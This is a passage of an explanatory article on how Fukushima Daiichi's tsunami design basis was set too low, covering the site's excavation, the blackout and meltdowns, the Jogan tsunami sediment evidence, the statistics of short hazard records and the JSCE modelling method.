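# Fukushima Daiichi and the Failure of Design-Basis Estimates for External Hazards

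## What a design basis is, and how the tsunami exceeded it

Engineers design a nuclear power plant to withstand earthquakes, floods and other outside threats up to a stated size. They choose that size before construction, and the regulator accepts it when granting the licence. At Fukushima Daiichi, a station of six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast, the size chosen for tsunamis was far too small. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 undersea earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded the site. The water knocked out nearly all the electricity the cooling systems relied on, and the fuel in three reactors melted.

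The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), obtained its permits between 1966 and 1972 based on a tsunami height of 3.122 m. It recalculated the height as 5.7 m in 2002, using a newer method, and updated it to 6.1 m in 2009. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*, a survey of the marks left on walls and slopes, found that the water in 2011 reached 14 to 15 m around most of the main buildings. All these heights are measured from O.P., the Onahama Port datum, which lies about 0.7 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay.

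The tsunami height in the permit never changed, as both TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) and the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) make clear. TEPCO made its later estimates voluntarily, and they had no effect on the licence. Some accounts, including the American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan*, incorrectly give 5.7 m as the licensed height.

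Figures for the 2011 wave vary too, mostly because they are for different kinds of height. TEPCO estimated by simulation that the tsunami was about 13 m high near the tide gauge. Inundation height is the level of the water among the buildings, where the flow piled up against obstacles. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee, in its *Overview of Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* (2011), puts it between 11.5 and 15.5 m around units 1 to 4, with 16 to 17 m in one corner. Run-up height is the height above sea level that a tsunami reaches on land, and TEPCO's survey found about 14.5 m.

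### The vocabulary of bounds

A design basis is the set of events, each of a stated size, that a plant must withstand without endangering the public. Some of these events begin inside the plant, such as a burst cooling pipe. Others are external hazards, which start outside the plant's own systems, such as earthquakes, volcanic eruptions, tsunamis, typhoons and aircraft crashes. Designers need a number for each hazard, such as a ground acceleration or a water level, before they can size a wall or decide where to put a pump.

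Designers cannot analyse every possible flood, so they set a bounding envelope that contains every event considered credible. A plant that survives the limiting case should survive all the lesser ones. At Fukushima Daiichi, the tsunami envelope ran from 3.122 m above O.P. to 1.918 m below it. It included a lower limit because a retreating sea can leave the cooling-water intakes dry.

A design envelope covers only the quantity it is defined for, such as shaking. Japanese practice assumed a magnitude 6.5 earthquake at every nuclear site, which gave every plant some earthquake resistance. But the IAEA notes that, as a result, operators ignored nearby faults whose shaking fell within the envelope, even though such a fault might also split the ground under a building.

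A beyond-design-basis event is larger than the events a plant was designed to withstand, or different in kind. The 2011 tsunami was larger, and the simultaneous loss of mains, generators and batteries that followed within minutes was different in kind. Designers had considered losing alternating current for some hours, but had assumed the batteries would still work. Most reactors then running elsewhere may have been designed on the same assumption.

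How much damage a plant suffers when a hazard exceeds its design basis depends on the type of hazard. Floods are prone to cliff-edge effects, in which a small increase in the size of a hazard causes a large jump in damage. If the ground around a building lies at 10 m, its doors stay dry when the water reaches 9.5 m, but its basement floods when the water reaches 11 m.

The earthquake's shaking exceeded the design basis by less than the tsunami did. In the basements of units 2, 3 and 5, the east–west acceleration exceeded even the revised design basis of 2008. The largest excess was about a quarter, at unit 2, which recorded 550 gal against a design value of 438 (one gal is one centimetre per second squared). The American Nuclear Society judged this too little to disable safety systems, and they kept working until the tsunami arrived.

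### The site, by height

The natural ground at Fukushima Daiichi stood 30 to 35 m above O.P., and TEPCO cut away more than 20 m of it. Lowering the site made it cheaper to pump seawater up to the condensers, made it easier to land heavy equipment, and allowed the foundations to sit on firm rock. The IAEA concludes that the cost of cooling water was the main reason for the choice, which relied on the belief that floods posed no threat at that level. Fukushima Daiichi was therefore considered a "dry site", where everything important to safety sits above the design flood.

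| Height relative to O.P. | What was there |
|---|---|
| +30 to 35 m | Natural ground before excavation |
| +14 to 15 m | Water around most of the main buildings, 11 March 2011 |
| +13 m | Ground at units 5 and 6 |
| +10 m | Ground at units 1 to 4 |
| +5.7 m, later +6.1 m | TEPCO's re-evaluated tsunami heights |
| +4 m | Ground at the seawater pumps |
| +3.122 m | Licensed tsunami height |
| about +2 m | Most emergency generators of units 1 to 5 |

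The seawater pumps had to be low to draw water. They carried heat from the reactors to the ocean and cooled most of the emergency diesel generators. After the 2002 recalculation, TEPCO raised pump equipment by 20 cm, among other changes.

Ten of the thirteen generators stood in basements. At units 5 and 6, and presumably at the others, the designers had put these heavy machines on the lowest floor to deal with vibration and earthquakes, but this made them more exposed to flooding. Most of the emergency switchboards, which pass current from the generators to the pumps and valves, were also low in the buildings, as were the batteries of units 1, 2 and 4. Unit 3's batteries were half a storey higher, which mattered when the tsunami flooded the plant.

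### From earthquake to station blackout

The earthquake struck at 14:46. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running, and their control rods went in automatically within about a minute, stopping the chain reaction. Units 4, 5 and 6 were already shut down for maintenance. Even after a reactor shuts down, radioactive fission products in the fuel keep decaying and releasing heat, at first at a few per cent of full power and then less. Without cooling, this heat will destroy the fuel.

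By 14:49 the station had lost its connection to the grid. Seven transmission lines served it, but six came from a single substation and several shared pylons. One line was out of service for work on its switchgear. Shaken equipment and arcing cables tripped the breakers on others, a landslip brought down a pylon carrying two lines, and a cable failed on the seventh.

The plant was designed for this, and twelve of its thirteen generators started automatically and cooling continued. The thirteenth was out of service, possibly dismantled for inspection. The parliamentary inquiry into the accident later raised the possibility that the earthquake had broken a pipe or stopped a generator at unit 1 before the tsunami arrived. The IAEA rejects this because the recorded data show that the generators failed immediately after the seawater pumps. Radiation and contaminated water long kept inspectors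 out of many of the rooms concerned, so the evidence comes more from instrument records and analysis than from direct inspection.

The first wave arrived at 15:27 and did little damage. The second, at about 15:36, covered the pumps at the 4 m level and flooded the ground at the 10 m level to a depth of up to 5.5 m. Water entered the buildings through doors, equipment hatches, the generators' air intakes, and the trenches that carried pipes and cables. A repair team later found signs in the basement of unit 1 that water had reached a height of about 1.5 m on one generator.

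By 15:41 units 1 to 5 were in station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power from both the grid and the plant's emergency generators. Water had also reached the batteries of units 1, 2 and 4. The instruments in those control rooms stopped working, so the operators could no longer see the water level or pressure in a reactor.

### From blackout to melted fuel

Each of the three hot reactors still had a cooling system that needed no alternating current. Whether these systems kept working depended on which valves happened to be open.

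Unit 1 had isolation condensers, tanks of water in which steam from the reactor condenses and runs back by gravity. Operators had been switching one of them on and off to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and it was off when the wave hit. When battery power was lost, the control logic signaled the valves to close in case a pipe had broken, a fail-safe response that would have been right for a leak. Unit 1 lost its cooling almost at once, and the Investigation Committee thinks it very probable that all the valves had closed, or nearly so.

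At unit 2, a pump driven by the reactor's own steam was running when the batteries failed. Its valves lost power before the same kind of logic could close them, so they stayed open and the pump ran uncontrolled for nearly three days. Unit 3 still had battery power, and its operators kept a similar pump running for about 20 hours. A second steam-driven system then took over until the operators stopped it early on 13 March.

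The remaining option was to pump in water with fire engines, which worked only if the pressure in the reactors was low. Lowering the pressure meant opening relief valves, which needed battery power and compressed air, and both were scarce. All three reactors had melted down within 72 hours of the loss of power, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). Hot fuel cladding reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded in the buildings of units 1, 3 and 4. The hydrogen had reached unit 4 through a shared vent pipe. By the evening of 12 March, the government had ordered everyone within 20 km of the plant to leave.

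### The generator that survived

Units 5 and 6 also lost the grid and their seawater pumps, yet both reached cold shutdown, a stable state with the coolant below boiling point, on 20 March. Four of their five generators were water-cooled and stopped because their cooling pumps had failed, although the generators themselves were not flooded. The fifth, 6B, was air-cooled. It stood on the ground floor of its own building, where the ground was 3 m higher than at units 1 to 4 and the water was no more than about 1.5 m deep. Both it and its switchboard stayed dry. Workers ran temporary cables from it to unit 5, recharged the batteries there, and lowered submersible pumps into the sea to replace the flooded ones. They had more time to do this because neither reactor had run for at least two months and the fuel was giving off much less heat.

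Air cooling alone would not have been enough. Units 2 and 4 also each had an air-cooled generator, on the ground floor of a shared building. The flood left both machines undamaged but submerged their switchboards in the basement below, so the generators could not deliver power.

TEPCO had added these three machines in the 1990s as part of its preparations for severe accidents. Air cooling saved two reactors, but TEPCO had chosen it because the existing seawater system had no spare capacity, with little thought of floods.

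### One number, several layers

Nuclear engineers design plants with successive levels of protection, a principle called defence in depth. The levels are sound construction to prevent faults, systems to catch faults early, emergency cooling to control accidents within the design basis, measures for severe accidents beyond it, and off-site emergency response. A failure at one level should leave the next intact, but this holds only to the extent that the levels are independent.

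The emergency generators at Fukushima Daiichi were vulnerable to flooding. The designers had guarded against single failures by duplicating equipment, and the IAEA finds that the emergency power supply formally met its requirements in force at the time. Having two generators per unit protects against the breakdown of one, but not against a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components meant to back each other up.

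Suppose that in an emergency each of two generators has a 1 in 100 chance, *p*, of failing independently, and that the basement housing both has a 1 in 1,000 chance, *f*, of flooding. The chance of losing both is then roughly *p*² + *f*, or 0.0001 + 0.001, and the flood accounts for about nine-tenths of it. Adding a third generator in the same basement would make the first term a hundred times smaller but would not change *f*. Reducing *f* requires moving a generator, sealing the room, or finding that the flood estimate is too high.

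In the real plant, many more components depended on that one term. Only three of the fifteen high-voltage emergency switchboards escaped the flood, and all three were at unit 6, so even a restored grid connection could not have powered the pumps of the other five units. Water also reached most of the lower-voltage boards, which left few places to connect the power trucks that TEPCO sent for. Neighbouring units could normally supply each other with electricity, but they had all flooded together. Even the measures against severe accidents, such as vents to relieve pressure in the reactor containment, needed electricity or compressed air to work from the control room. The IAEA judged that a comprehensive study of common causes of failure could have revealed this pattern, but the designers had not done one.

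Fukushima Daini, a TEPCO station about 12 km to the south, shows how much a single independent power supply mattered. The tsunami there was lower, about 9 m, but still disabled most of the emergency generators and seawater pumps. One grid line and the batteries survived, so the instruments still worked. According to the National Research Council, the operators used them to keep all four reactors cool while their colleagues replaced motors and laid nearly 9 km of temporary cable, and the last reactor reached cold shutdown on 15 March.

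## Collecting the record of past tsunamis

Before engineers can set a design height for tsunamis, they have to decide which past tsunamis to consider. For the Fukushima Daiichi permits, TEPCO relied only on the tsunami caused by the magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile on 22 May 1960, the largest earthquake ever recorded by instruments. The tsunami reached Japan about 23 hours later and raised the water to 3.122 m above O.P. at Onahama port, some 50 km south of the site. TEPCO used this reading as the maximum tsunami height to expect at the plant.

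According to the National Research Council, estimating from past tsunamis was common practice at the time, and the millimetre precision of the estimates has no significance. TEPCO also used the Chilean tsunami for Fukushima Daini, where its estimates ranged from 3.122 m for unit 1 to 3.705 m for units 3 and 4, a difference of more than half a metre within one site. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, report that the tsunami reached up to 6 m elsewhere in Japan and killed 138 people there.

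Engineers in the 1960s and 1970s knew that a historical record might be too short to contain the worst case. According to the IAEA, the usual remedy for earthquakes was to assume that one larger than the largest on record would strike at the point closest to the site. TEPCO's earthquake assessment for units 1 and 2 left out this margin, and TEPCO likewise used the tsunami height recorded at Onahama without increasing it.

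Local history seemed to support a low figure. The worst Japanese tsunamis of the previous hundred years struck Sanriku, the rugged coast north of Sendai. The 1896 tsunami rose to 38 m there and killed about 22,000 people, and the 1933 tsunami rose to 29 m and killed about 3,000. On the Sendai plain, which lies between Sanriku and Fukushima, both were no more than a few metres high. But researchers have since estimated that a tsunami in 1677 rose 3.5 to 7 m on the southern Fukushima coast, which exceeds the licensed height, though not at the plant itself.

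### Cutting down the bluff

The low figure made it look safe to cut the natural bluff, at least 30 m high, down to 10 m. Former employees later told the company that they had weighed the higher initial cost of digging deeper against savings on pumping for as long as the plant ran. The builders had to remove layers of clay and sandstone to reach firm ground.

Synolakis and Kânoğlu concede that the bedrock argument had some merit, because buildings founded near bedrock shake less in an earthquake. TEPCO was in effect giving up height above the sea for firmer ground. The plant was licensed for a tsunami of 3.122 m, so it still seemed to have almost 7 m to spare.

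### A tsunami in a chronicle

There was older evidence of a much larger tsunami. In the *Nihon Sandai Jitsuroku*, an official history of Japan, court historians described a great earthquake in the north-east in July 869. Walls, gates and storehouses collapsed, the sea roared like thunder, and water spread over fields and roads as far as a castle town. About 1,000 people drowned, with no time to take to boats or climb the hills. Most scholars think the castle was Tagajo, just north of Sendai, although some place it further south, at Iwanuma. Researchers call the flood the Jogan tsunami, after its era.

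Seismologists knew of the 869 Jogan tsunami long before the plant existed. *Assessing the magnitude of the 869 Jogan tsunami using sedimentary deposits* (Sugawara, Goto and colleagues, 2012) traces the first study to 1906 and the first estimate of the earthquake's magnitude, 8.6, to 1951. A 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis gave the tsunami one of the highest intensity ratings of any in Japan and cited 19 earlier studies of it. Synolakis and Kânoğlu use this catalogue to rebut the claim that nobody had documented the tsunami until 2001.

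The chronicle contains no wave height and no map of the flood, so nobody could have used it to calculate how high the water rose at the future site of Fukushima Daiichi, nearly 100 km to the south. A designer could still have treated it as a reason for caution, as the engineers of the Onagawa plant did in 1968 when they chose a much higher site.

### Finding and dating the sand

In the late 1980s geologists began to find physical traces of the Jogan tsunami. A tsunami that crosses a beach picks up sand, carries it inland, and drops it as the current slows. On the Sendai plain, this sand stands out against the peat and mud that built up over centuries in marshes behind the old beach ridges. Most of these marshes are now rice paddies. Researchers push corers or flat steel samplers into the ground along lines running inland from the shore, usually taking a sample every few tens of metres. At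 more than 100 excavation sites on the plain, the Jogan sand was 8 cm thick on average and 30 cm at most.

Storm surges and river floods also leave sand behind. To identify tsunami sand, geologists look for a layer that extends far inland, away from rivers, and becomes thinner and finer with distance from the sea. Torn-up lumps of the old soil at its base suggest a violent current. Microscopic remains of diatoms, single-celled algae with glassy shells, can show whether the sand came from salt or fresh water. Closed coastal lakes trap sediment washed in from the sea, and Sawai et al. (2008) searched one south of Sendai for traces of the Jogan tsunami and of another in 1611.

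The sand is less securely identified as a tsunami deposit in some places than in others. According to Sugawara and colleagues, most surveys relied on the sand's appearance and age, and only eight survey areas had chemical or microfossil tests.

Dating the Jogan layer was unusually easy because the volcano Towada erupted in 915 and spread a pale ash over the region. A sand layer directly beneath this ash is probably only a few decades older. As a check, radiocarbon dates from plant remains in the surrounding mud at Sendai put the sand between about 790 and 950, a range that includes the Jogan tsunami of 869.

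To estimate the flooded area from the sand deposits, researchers also need to know where the coastline was at the time. Rivers have been extending the plain seaward, and geologists estimate from the ages of its beach ridges that the coastline in 869 was about 1 km inland of today's. A deposit 4 km from the modern beach therefore shows that the flood travelled about 3 km inland.

Geologists estimated how often giant tsunamis recur by dating sand layers below the Jogan one. In 2001 Koji Minoura's team at Tohoku University described two such layers, which they dated to roughly 2,000 and 2,800 years ago. They concluded that giant tsunamis had struck the plain three times in 3,000 years, at intervals of 800 to 1,100 years. More than 1,100 years had passed since the Jogan tsunami of 869, so they warned that the possibility of another was high. Later surveys widened the estimated interval to between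 600 and 1,300 years.

### From sand to an earthquake

Researchers need a fault model to estimate a past tsunami's height at one place from the area it flooded on a plain elsewhere. The model describes the size, position and movement of the fault that caused the tsunami.

Minoura's team estimated the magnitude from the damage at Tagajo. They used the empirical formula log *r* = 0.50*M* − 1.85, where *M* is the magnitude and *r* is the radius in kilometres of the area that shook at least as hard as Tagajo probably did. They placed the earthquake 150 to 200 km offshore. A radius of 200 km gives their published magnitude of 8.3, while 150 km gives just over 8.0. In their simulation, a fault 200 km long and 85 km wide produced waves that reached up to 8 m on the shore of Sendai Bay and flooded the old plain for about 4 km.

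*Numerical simulation of the AD 869 Jogan tsunami* (Satake, Namegaya and Yamaki, 2008) tested the tsunami's source more systematically. The study used sand deposits found about 1 to 3 km from the old coastline on the Sendai plain and more than 3 km from it on the Ishinomaki plain. The researchers removed modern structures from the terrain, restored the old coastline and beach ridges, and computed the flood from each of ten faults. Then, along eight lines, they compared how far inland the computed flood reached with how far inland the sand had been found.

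| Fault | Slip | Magnitude | Distance flooded ÷ distance to furthest sand (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaward of the Japan Trench, as in 1933 | 5 m | 8.1 | 0.01 |
| Close to the trench, as in 1896 | 5 m | 8.1 | 0.24 |
| Within Sendai Bay | 5 m | 7.3 | 0.12 |
| Plate boundary, five versions | 5 m | 8.1–8.3 | 0.51–0.78 |
| Plate boundary, 100 km long and 100 km wide | 10 m | 8.3 | 0.99 |
| Plate boundary, 200 km long and 100 km wide | 7 m | 8.4 | 0.99 |

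The plate boundary here is the sloping surface along which the Pacific plate slides beneath Japan. Repeats of the two famous Sanriku earthquakes did not come close to explaining the sand deposits. Two other models fitted almost equally well, but one had a longer fault that reached further south, which mattered for Fukushima. Satake and colleagues wrote that determining the fault's length would require surveys to the north, in Iwate, and to the south, in Fukushima and Ibaraki.

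One such survey had already found Jogan sand about 1.5 km inland at Ukedo, a river mouth a few kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi. Namegaya, Satake and Yamaki (2010), in *Numerical simulation of the AD 869 Jogan tsunami*, reran the calculation with this site included. The simulated water from the 100 km fault stopped about 0.5 km short of the sand. When they moved that fault 50 km south, the water reached Ukedo but no longer reached the furthest sand at Ishinomaki. Only the 200 km fault, with a magnitude of 8.4, could account for the sand at all three places.

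The journal accepted this paper in November 2010, less than four months before the disaster. By then TEPCO had tried the 2008 models in calculations for its own site.

### What the sand leaves out

The inland edge of the sand marks only the minimum extent of the flood, because water can keep flowing after it has dropped its sand. Satake and colleagues noted this in 2008, but they had no good way to tell how much farther the Jogan water went. The difference could be measured after the 2011 tsunami. On one part of the Sendai plain, the water travelled 4.5 km inland, but sand more than half a centimetre thick stopped at about 2.8 km, or 62% of the way. In other modern tsunamis, that figure has ranged from about 50% to nearly 100%.

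If the furthest Jogan sand lies 3 km from the old coast, and the sand reached 62% as far inland as the water, the water would have reached 4.8 km. Sugawara and colleagues cite a preliminary estimate of 85% for the Jogan tsunami itself, based on the strength of current needed to erode the soil. At that percentage, the water would have reached 3.5 km. A fault model that only has to produce flooding as far as the sand can therefore underestimate the earthquake, which is why researchers gave the magnitude as "at least" 8.4.

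The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0, while models of the Jogan earthquake gave 8.4, which corresponds to only about a tenth as much energy. Yet the two tsunamis flooded the Sendai plain to a similar extent. Shishikura, Sawai and colleagues compared the sand deposits from both in *Comparison of tsunami inundation limit* and found them roughly equal in extent. Sugawara and colleagues corrected for the change in the coastline and for flooding beyond the sand, and put the Jogan flood at 70 to 88% of the 2011 flood. Either the Jogan earthquake was larger than the models implied, or the 2011 earthquake was bigger than its predecessor, and the deposits do not settle which. They were a fair guide to how much of the plain a tsunami could flood, but not to how large the earthquake could be.

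Missing sand is even harder to interpret. Before 2011, researchers had identified the Jogan deposit in all 13 areas they had searched between Ishinomaki and Namie, the town that includes Ukedo. They had not detected it in 14 other areas, mostly along the steeper coasts to the north and south. Sometimes the sediment of the right age was missing, or ploughing and building had disturbed it. A rocky shore may also have had little sand for the sea to carry. Most of the surveyors therefore declined to conclude that the tsunami had missed these areas. After 2011, other researchers reported possible Jogan deposits of gravel at two of the northern ones.

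The Fukushima Daiichi site is an extreme case. Synolakis and Kânoğlu quote a newspaper in which a seismologist on the official investigation committee said the site had no record of great tsunami damage because of its high cliff. In 869, a 15 m wave could have broken against the 30 m bluff without leaving sand on top or harming anyone. TEPCO built the plant on ground 20 m lower, so the lack of earlier damage did not show that the plant would be safe.

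### How little a short record rules out

Even a complete record can be misleading if it is short. If large tsunamis strike a site independently of one another at a constant average rate of *r* per year, the chance of none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*), and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−*rT*).

For an event that happens once in 1,000 years on average, *r* is 0.001. Over 400 years, *rT* is 0.4, and the chance that the record contains such an event is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. Four hundred years is realistic because researchers could use local documents to tell storm deposits from tsunami deposits near Sendai only about that far back. Seismometer records go back only about a hundred years, according to *Reconstruction of the 869 Jogan tsunami* (2013).

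The same formula gives the highest rate consistent with an empty record. At 95% confidence, this is the rate at which the chance of seeing no event falls to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *rT* must be about 3, so the limit is 3/*T*. After 400 years without a large tsunami, the true rate could still be as high as 3/400 a year, or about one every 133 years.

| Length of record | Chance that it contains a once-in-1,000-years event | Highest rate still allowed if it contains none (95% confidence) |
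|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10% | 1 in 33 years |
| 400 years | 33% | 1 in 133 years |
| 1,000 years | 63% | 1 in 333 years |
| 3,000 years | 95% | 1 in 1,000 years |
| 30,000 years | almost 100% | 1 in 10,000 years |

The last row matters to nuclear regulators because the IAEA's guidance, as described in *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), calls for protection against events that may occur only once in 10,000 years. The guidance also calls for collecting prehistoric as well as historical data. To rule out a higher rate from the record alone, a site would need about 30,000 years without an event. No coast has such a record, because 30,000 years ago the sea was far lower and the shoreline was somewhere else.

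The sand on the Sendai plain extends the record to about 3,000 years and shows three tsunamis, which gives a direct estimate of one in 1,000 years. With so few events, that estimate is very uncertain. The standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three puts the long-run average anywhere between one in about 340 years and one in about 4,800. The published intervals, such as 600 to 1,300 years, describe the gaps between the layers that geologists happened to find, so they make the average rate seem better known than it is.

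All these figures assume a constant rate, so a once-in-1,000-years tsunami is as likely next year as it was the year after the last one. Faults may not behave like this. Strain builds up between earthquakes, so the danger may be low just after a rupture and rise over the centuries. Minoura's team reasoned this way when they treated the 1,100 years since 869 as a warning.

The figures are also based on the assumption that every large event left a trace that somebody would have noticed. If a record includes only half of them, 400 years of it are equivalent to 200 years of a complete record, and the upper limit on the rate doubles to 6/400 a year.

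A record of many smaller earthquakes also doesn't make up for the missing large ones. Off Miyagi, the prefecture around Sendai, earthquakes of magnitude 7 to 8 occur about every 37 years, and the one in 1978 raised a tsunami of only half a metre on the Sendai plain. A century of such events provides a good deal of information about the next one of the same kind, but almost none about a tsunami like the Jogan tsunami of 869.

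Researchers can learn more from a short record by combining records from many coasts. Acton and Hibbs cite a list of twelve tsunamis since 1498 that exceeded 10 m somewhere in or around Japan, six of which exceeded 20 m. That is about one every 40 years across Japan, though far less often at any single site. But the combined record applies to Fukushima only if the faults off its coast can produce the same kinds of earthquake as faults elsewhere, and counting past tsunamis cannot establish that.

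## Modelling the source and computing the wave

From the mid-1970s, engineers could supplement records of past tsunamis with calculations. They could choose a fault under the sea, calculate how its movement would lift the seabed, and compute the resulting wave's path to the coast. Japanese utilities did this plant by plant, because under the national safety guideline, designers had to consider tsunamis but could choose their own method. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) set out a common procedure. Kenji Satake, whose team later modelled the Jogan tsunami, sat on the subcommittee that wrote it.

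*Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (JSCE, 2002) sets out a deterministic assessment, which uses the worst scenario judged credible and gives it no probability. The method covers only tsunamis caused by earthquakes. JSCE left out volcanoes and meteorites because they cause tsunamis less often. It left out landslides because it reasoned that a fault model fitted to the heights of a past tsunami already includes whatever a landslide added.

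### From a fault to a water level

Engineers begin with the historical tsunami that affected the site most, and look for a fault that would reproduce it. They treat the fault as a flat rectangle that slips by the same amount everywhere. Nine parameters describe it: two coordinates, the depth of the upper edge, the length, the width, the compass direction, the tilt, and the amount and direction of slip. Its size follows from

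*M*₀ = *μLWD* and log *M*₀ = 1.5*M* + 9.1,

where *L*, *W* and *D* are the length, width and slip in metres, *μ* is the rigidity of the rock, *M*₀ is the seismic moment in newton metres, and *M* is the magnitude. Doubling the moment raises the magnitude by only 0.2.

The sea surface initially takes the shape of the deformed seabed. A computer then calculates the water's motion over a grid in small time steps. Where the sea is shallower than 200 m, the equations must account for bottom friction and the steepening of the wave front. The simulation must run long enough to include later waves, since the first is not always the highest.

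Next comes a test of fit. At each of *n* places, engineers divide the recorded height *R* by the calculated height *H* to get a ratio *K*ᵢ. Two numbers summarise the ratios:

log *K* = (1/*n*) Σ log *K*ᵢ

log *κ* = √[(1/*n*) Σ (log *K*ᵢ)² − (log *K*)²]

*K* is the geometric mean of the ratios, and *κ* is the factor by which they typically scatter around it. JSCE accepts a model if 0.95 < *K* < 1.05 and *κ* < 1.45. If *K* falls outside its range, engineers multiply the calculated heights by *K*.

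Suppose a tsunami reached 4, 6 and 10 m at three villages, and the simulation gives 5, 6 and 8 m. The ratios of observed to simulated height are 0.8, 1 and 1.25, so *K* is exactly 1 and *κ* is 1.2. The model passes easily, although it puts the water 2 m too low at the village where the tsunami was highest. JSCE recognised that even when *K* is 1, there is a 50% chance that the true height at a given site was above the calculated one.

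To model possible future tsunamis, JSCE divided the sea along the Japan Trench and the southern Kuril Trench into eight regions and gave each a maximum magnitude based on the largest historical earthquake there. Five of the eight matter most for the coast between Sanriku and Tokyo.

| Region | Model earthquake | Fault length × width | Slip | Maximum magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, trench off Sanriku | 1896 | 210 × 50 km | 9.7 m | 8.3 |
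| 4, trench off Sanriku | 1933 | 185 × 50 km | 6.6 m | 8.6 |
| 6, off Miyagi | 1978 | 26 × 65 km | 2.0 m | 7.7 |
| 7, off Fukushima | 1938 | 100 × 60 km | 2.3 m | 7.9 |
| 8, off the Boso peninsula, near Tokyo | 1677 | 200 × 50 km | 6.5 m | 8.2 |

For each region, engineers vary the fault's position, depth, compass direction, tilt and direction of slip, usually by about one standard deviation where past earthquakes provide enough data. They vary the most influential parameters first, keep the combination that is worst for the site, and then vary the rest. JSCE's list of parameters to vary does not include the magnitude or the amount of slip. JSCE wrote that it allowed for uncertainty in the magnitude only indirectly, by varying the other parameters.

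The engineers take the highest and lowest water levels that all these runs produce at the plant. They add the average high tide to the highest and the average low tide to the lowest. Finally, they check that the design tsunami exceeds every past tsunami as calculated at the site, and that the heights from all the runs, taken together, exceed every height recorded nearby.

### What TEPCO calculated

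TEPCO applied the method in 2002 with 145 simulations. According to the IAEA, the highest water, 5.7 m above O.P., came from region 7, where TEPCO modelled a repeat of the 1938 earthquake at magnitude 8 instead of 7.9. The lowest water, 3.6 m below O.P., came from a repeat of the 1960 earthquake in Chile. TEPCO later broke the 5.7 m down into a tsunami of 4.4 m and a tide of 1.3 m.

In 2009 TEPCO repeated the calculation with newer seabed surveys and tidal data. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a timeline it issued after the accident, gives a range of 5.4 to 5.7 m for the first calculation and 5.4 to 6.1 m for the second. Both calculations used the same earthquakes, so the 0.4 m increase in the upper figure came entirely from better data about the sea near the plant.

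A level of 5.7 m would put 1.7 m of water over the ground where the seawater pumps stood, but the reactor buildings would stand more than 4 m above the water. TEPCO made correspondingly modest changes. In 2002 it raised pump equipment, made buildings more watertight and wrote new procedures. In 2007 it checked the plant against tsunami scenarios from two prefectures' disaster plans, which gave levels of 4.7 m and about 5 m, so it made no changes. After the 2009 calculation it raised pumps again. The IAEA could not establish whether TEPCO had raised whole pumps or only their motors, and received no details showing that the associated electrical equipment and instruments were also protected.

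### The empty stretch of trench

The Japan Trench is where the Pacific plate starts to slide beneath Japan. JSCE placed sources with large slips along the trench off Sanriku, north of Fukushima, and off Boso, to the south, but none on the stretch between them. The only source directly off Fukushima was the 1938 earthquake, which was closer to land, deeper and much smaller than the trench sources.

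TEPCO explains in its timeline that there was no source model for that stretch because no tsunami had happened there. Two of JSCE's choices led to this. First, it took its tectonic map from a 1991 study that divided the seabed into large blocks, but noted that earthquakes of a given type had not occurred throughout each block, so it let engineers confine a source to the part where such earthquakes were known. Second, it assumed that on coasts with repeated earthquakes, such as the Pacific coast, the largest one in each region had already happened, although the record was too short to support this.

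Varying the parameters could not reveal that the list lacked a large earthquake on the trench off Fukushima. Each of the 145 runs started from a listed earthquake, and slightly shifting or tilting its fault never produced a large one there. More runs would have covered the same earthquakes more thoroughly, and their similar results would have made the answer look more certain than it was.

Five months after JSCE published its method, the government concluded in its long-term evaluation that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the northern trench, including the stretch off Fukushima. TEPCO did not model such a source until 2008, when it used the same hydrodynamics as before and calculated water levels well above the plant's 10 m ground level. The IAEA concludes that the JSCE method could give conservative heights as long as its users chose the right source and magnitude.

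The Onagawa plant, about 120 km to the north, also shows how much the source mattered. Its operator used the same JSCE method in 2002 and calculated a tsunami height of 13.6 m, because the dominant source there was a large earthquake off Sanriku. The shape of the coast explains some of the difference from Fukushima. Onagawa lies among V-shaped inlets that amplify tsunamis, while the coast at Fukushima Daiichi is nearly straight.

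### How the wave grows

A simple calculation shows why the choice of source outweighs most other choices. The energy in each square metre of a long wave is proportional to the square of its height *H*, and it travels at a speed of √(*gh*), where *h* is the water depth and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. As the water gets shallower, the wave slows down. If no energy is lost or reflected, the flow of energy towards the shore stays the same, so *H*²√*h* is constant. This gives Green's law:

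*H*₂ = *H*₁ (*h*₁/*h*₂)^(1/4)

A wave 1 m high in 4,000 m of water travels at about 200 m/s. By the time it reaches a depth of 10 m, it has slowed to about 10 m/s and, by Green's law, grown to a height of 400^(1/4), or about 4.5 m. The law is only a rough guide in such shallow water, because the wave's height is no longer small compared with the depth. It also ignores friction, breaking and the focusing effect of headlands, and it cannot be used to calculate how far the water will climb on land.

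Because of the fourth root, errors in depth have little effect. If the deep water is really 3,500 m deep, the wave near the shore is only 3% lower. Errors in the source matter more, because the uplift of the seabed is proportional to the slip on the fault, and the wave in deep water is proportional to the uplift. Doubling the slip therefore roughly doubles the wave offshore, from 1 m to 2 m, and at a depth of 10 m the wave reaches about 8.9 m instead of 4.5 m. Yet on a fault of fixed size, doubling the slip raises the magnitude by only 0.2.

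The faults in JSCE's table differ by much more than a factor of two. The 1896 earthquake had a slip of 9.7 m, more than four times the 2.3 m slip of the 1938 earthquake. A fault like the 1896 one, if placed on the trench off Fukushima, would also be twice as long as the 1938 fault. Its wave would start in deeper water and so grow more as it approached the coast.

### Why magnitude 9 seemed impossible

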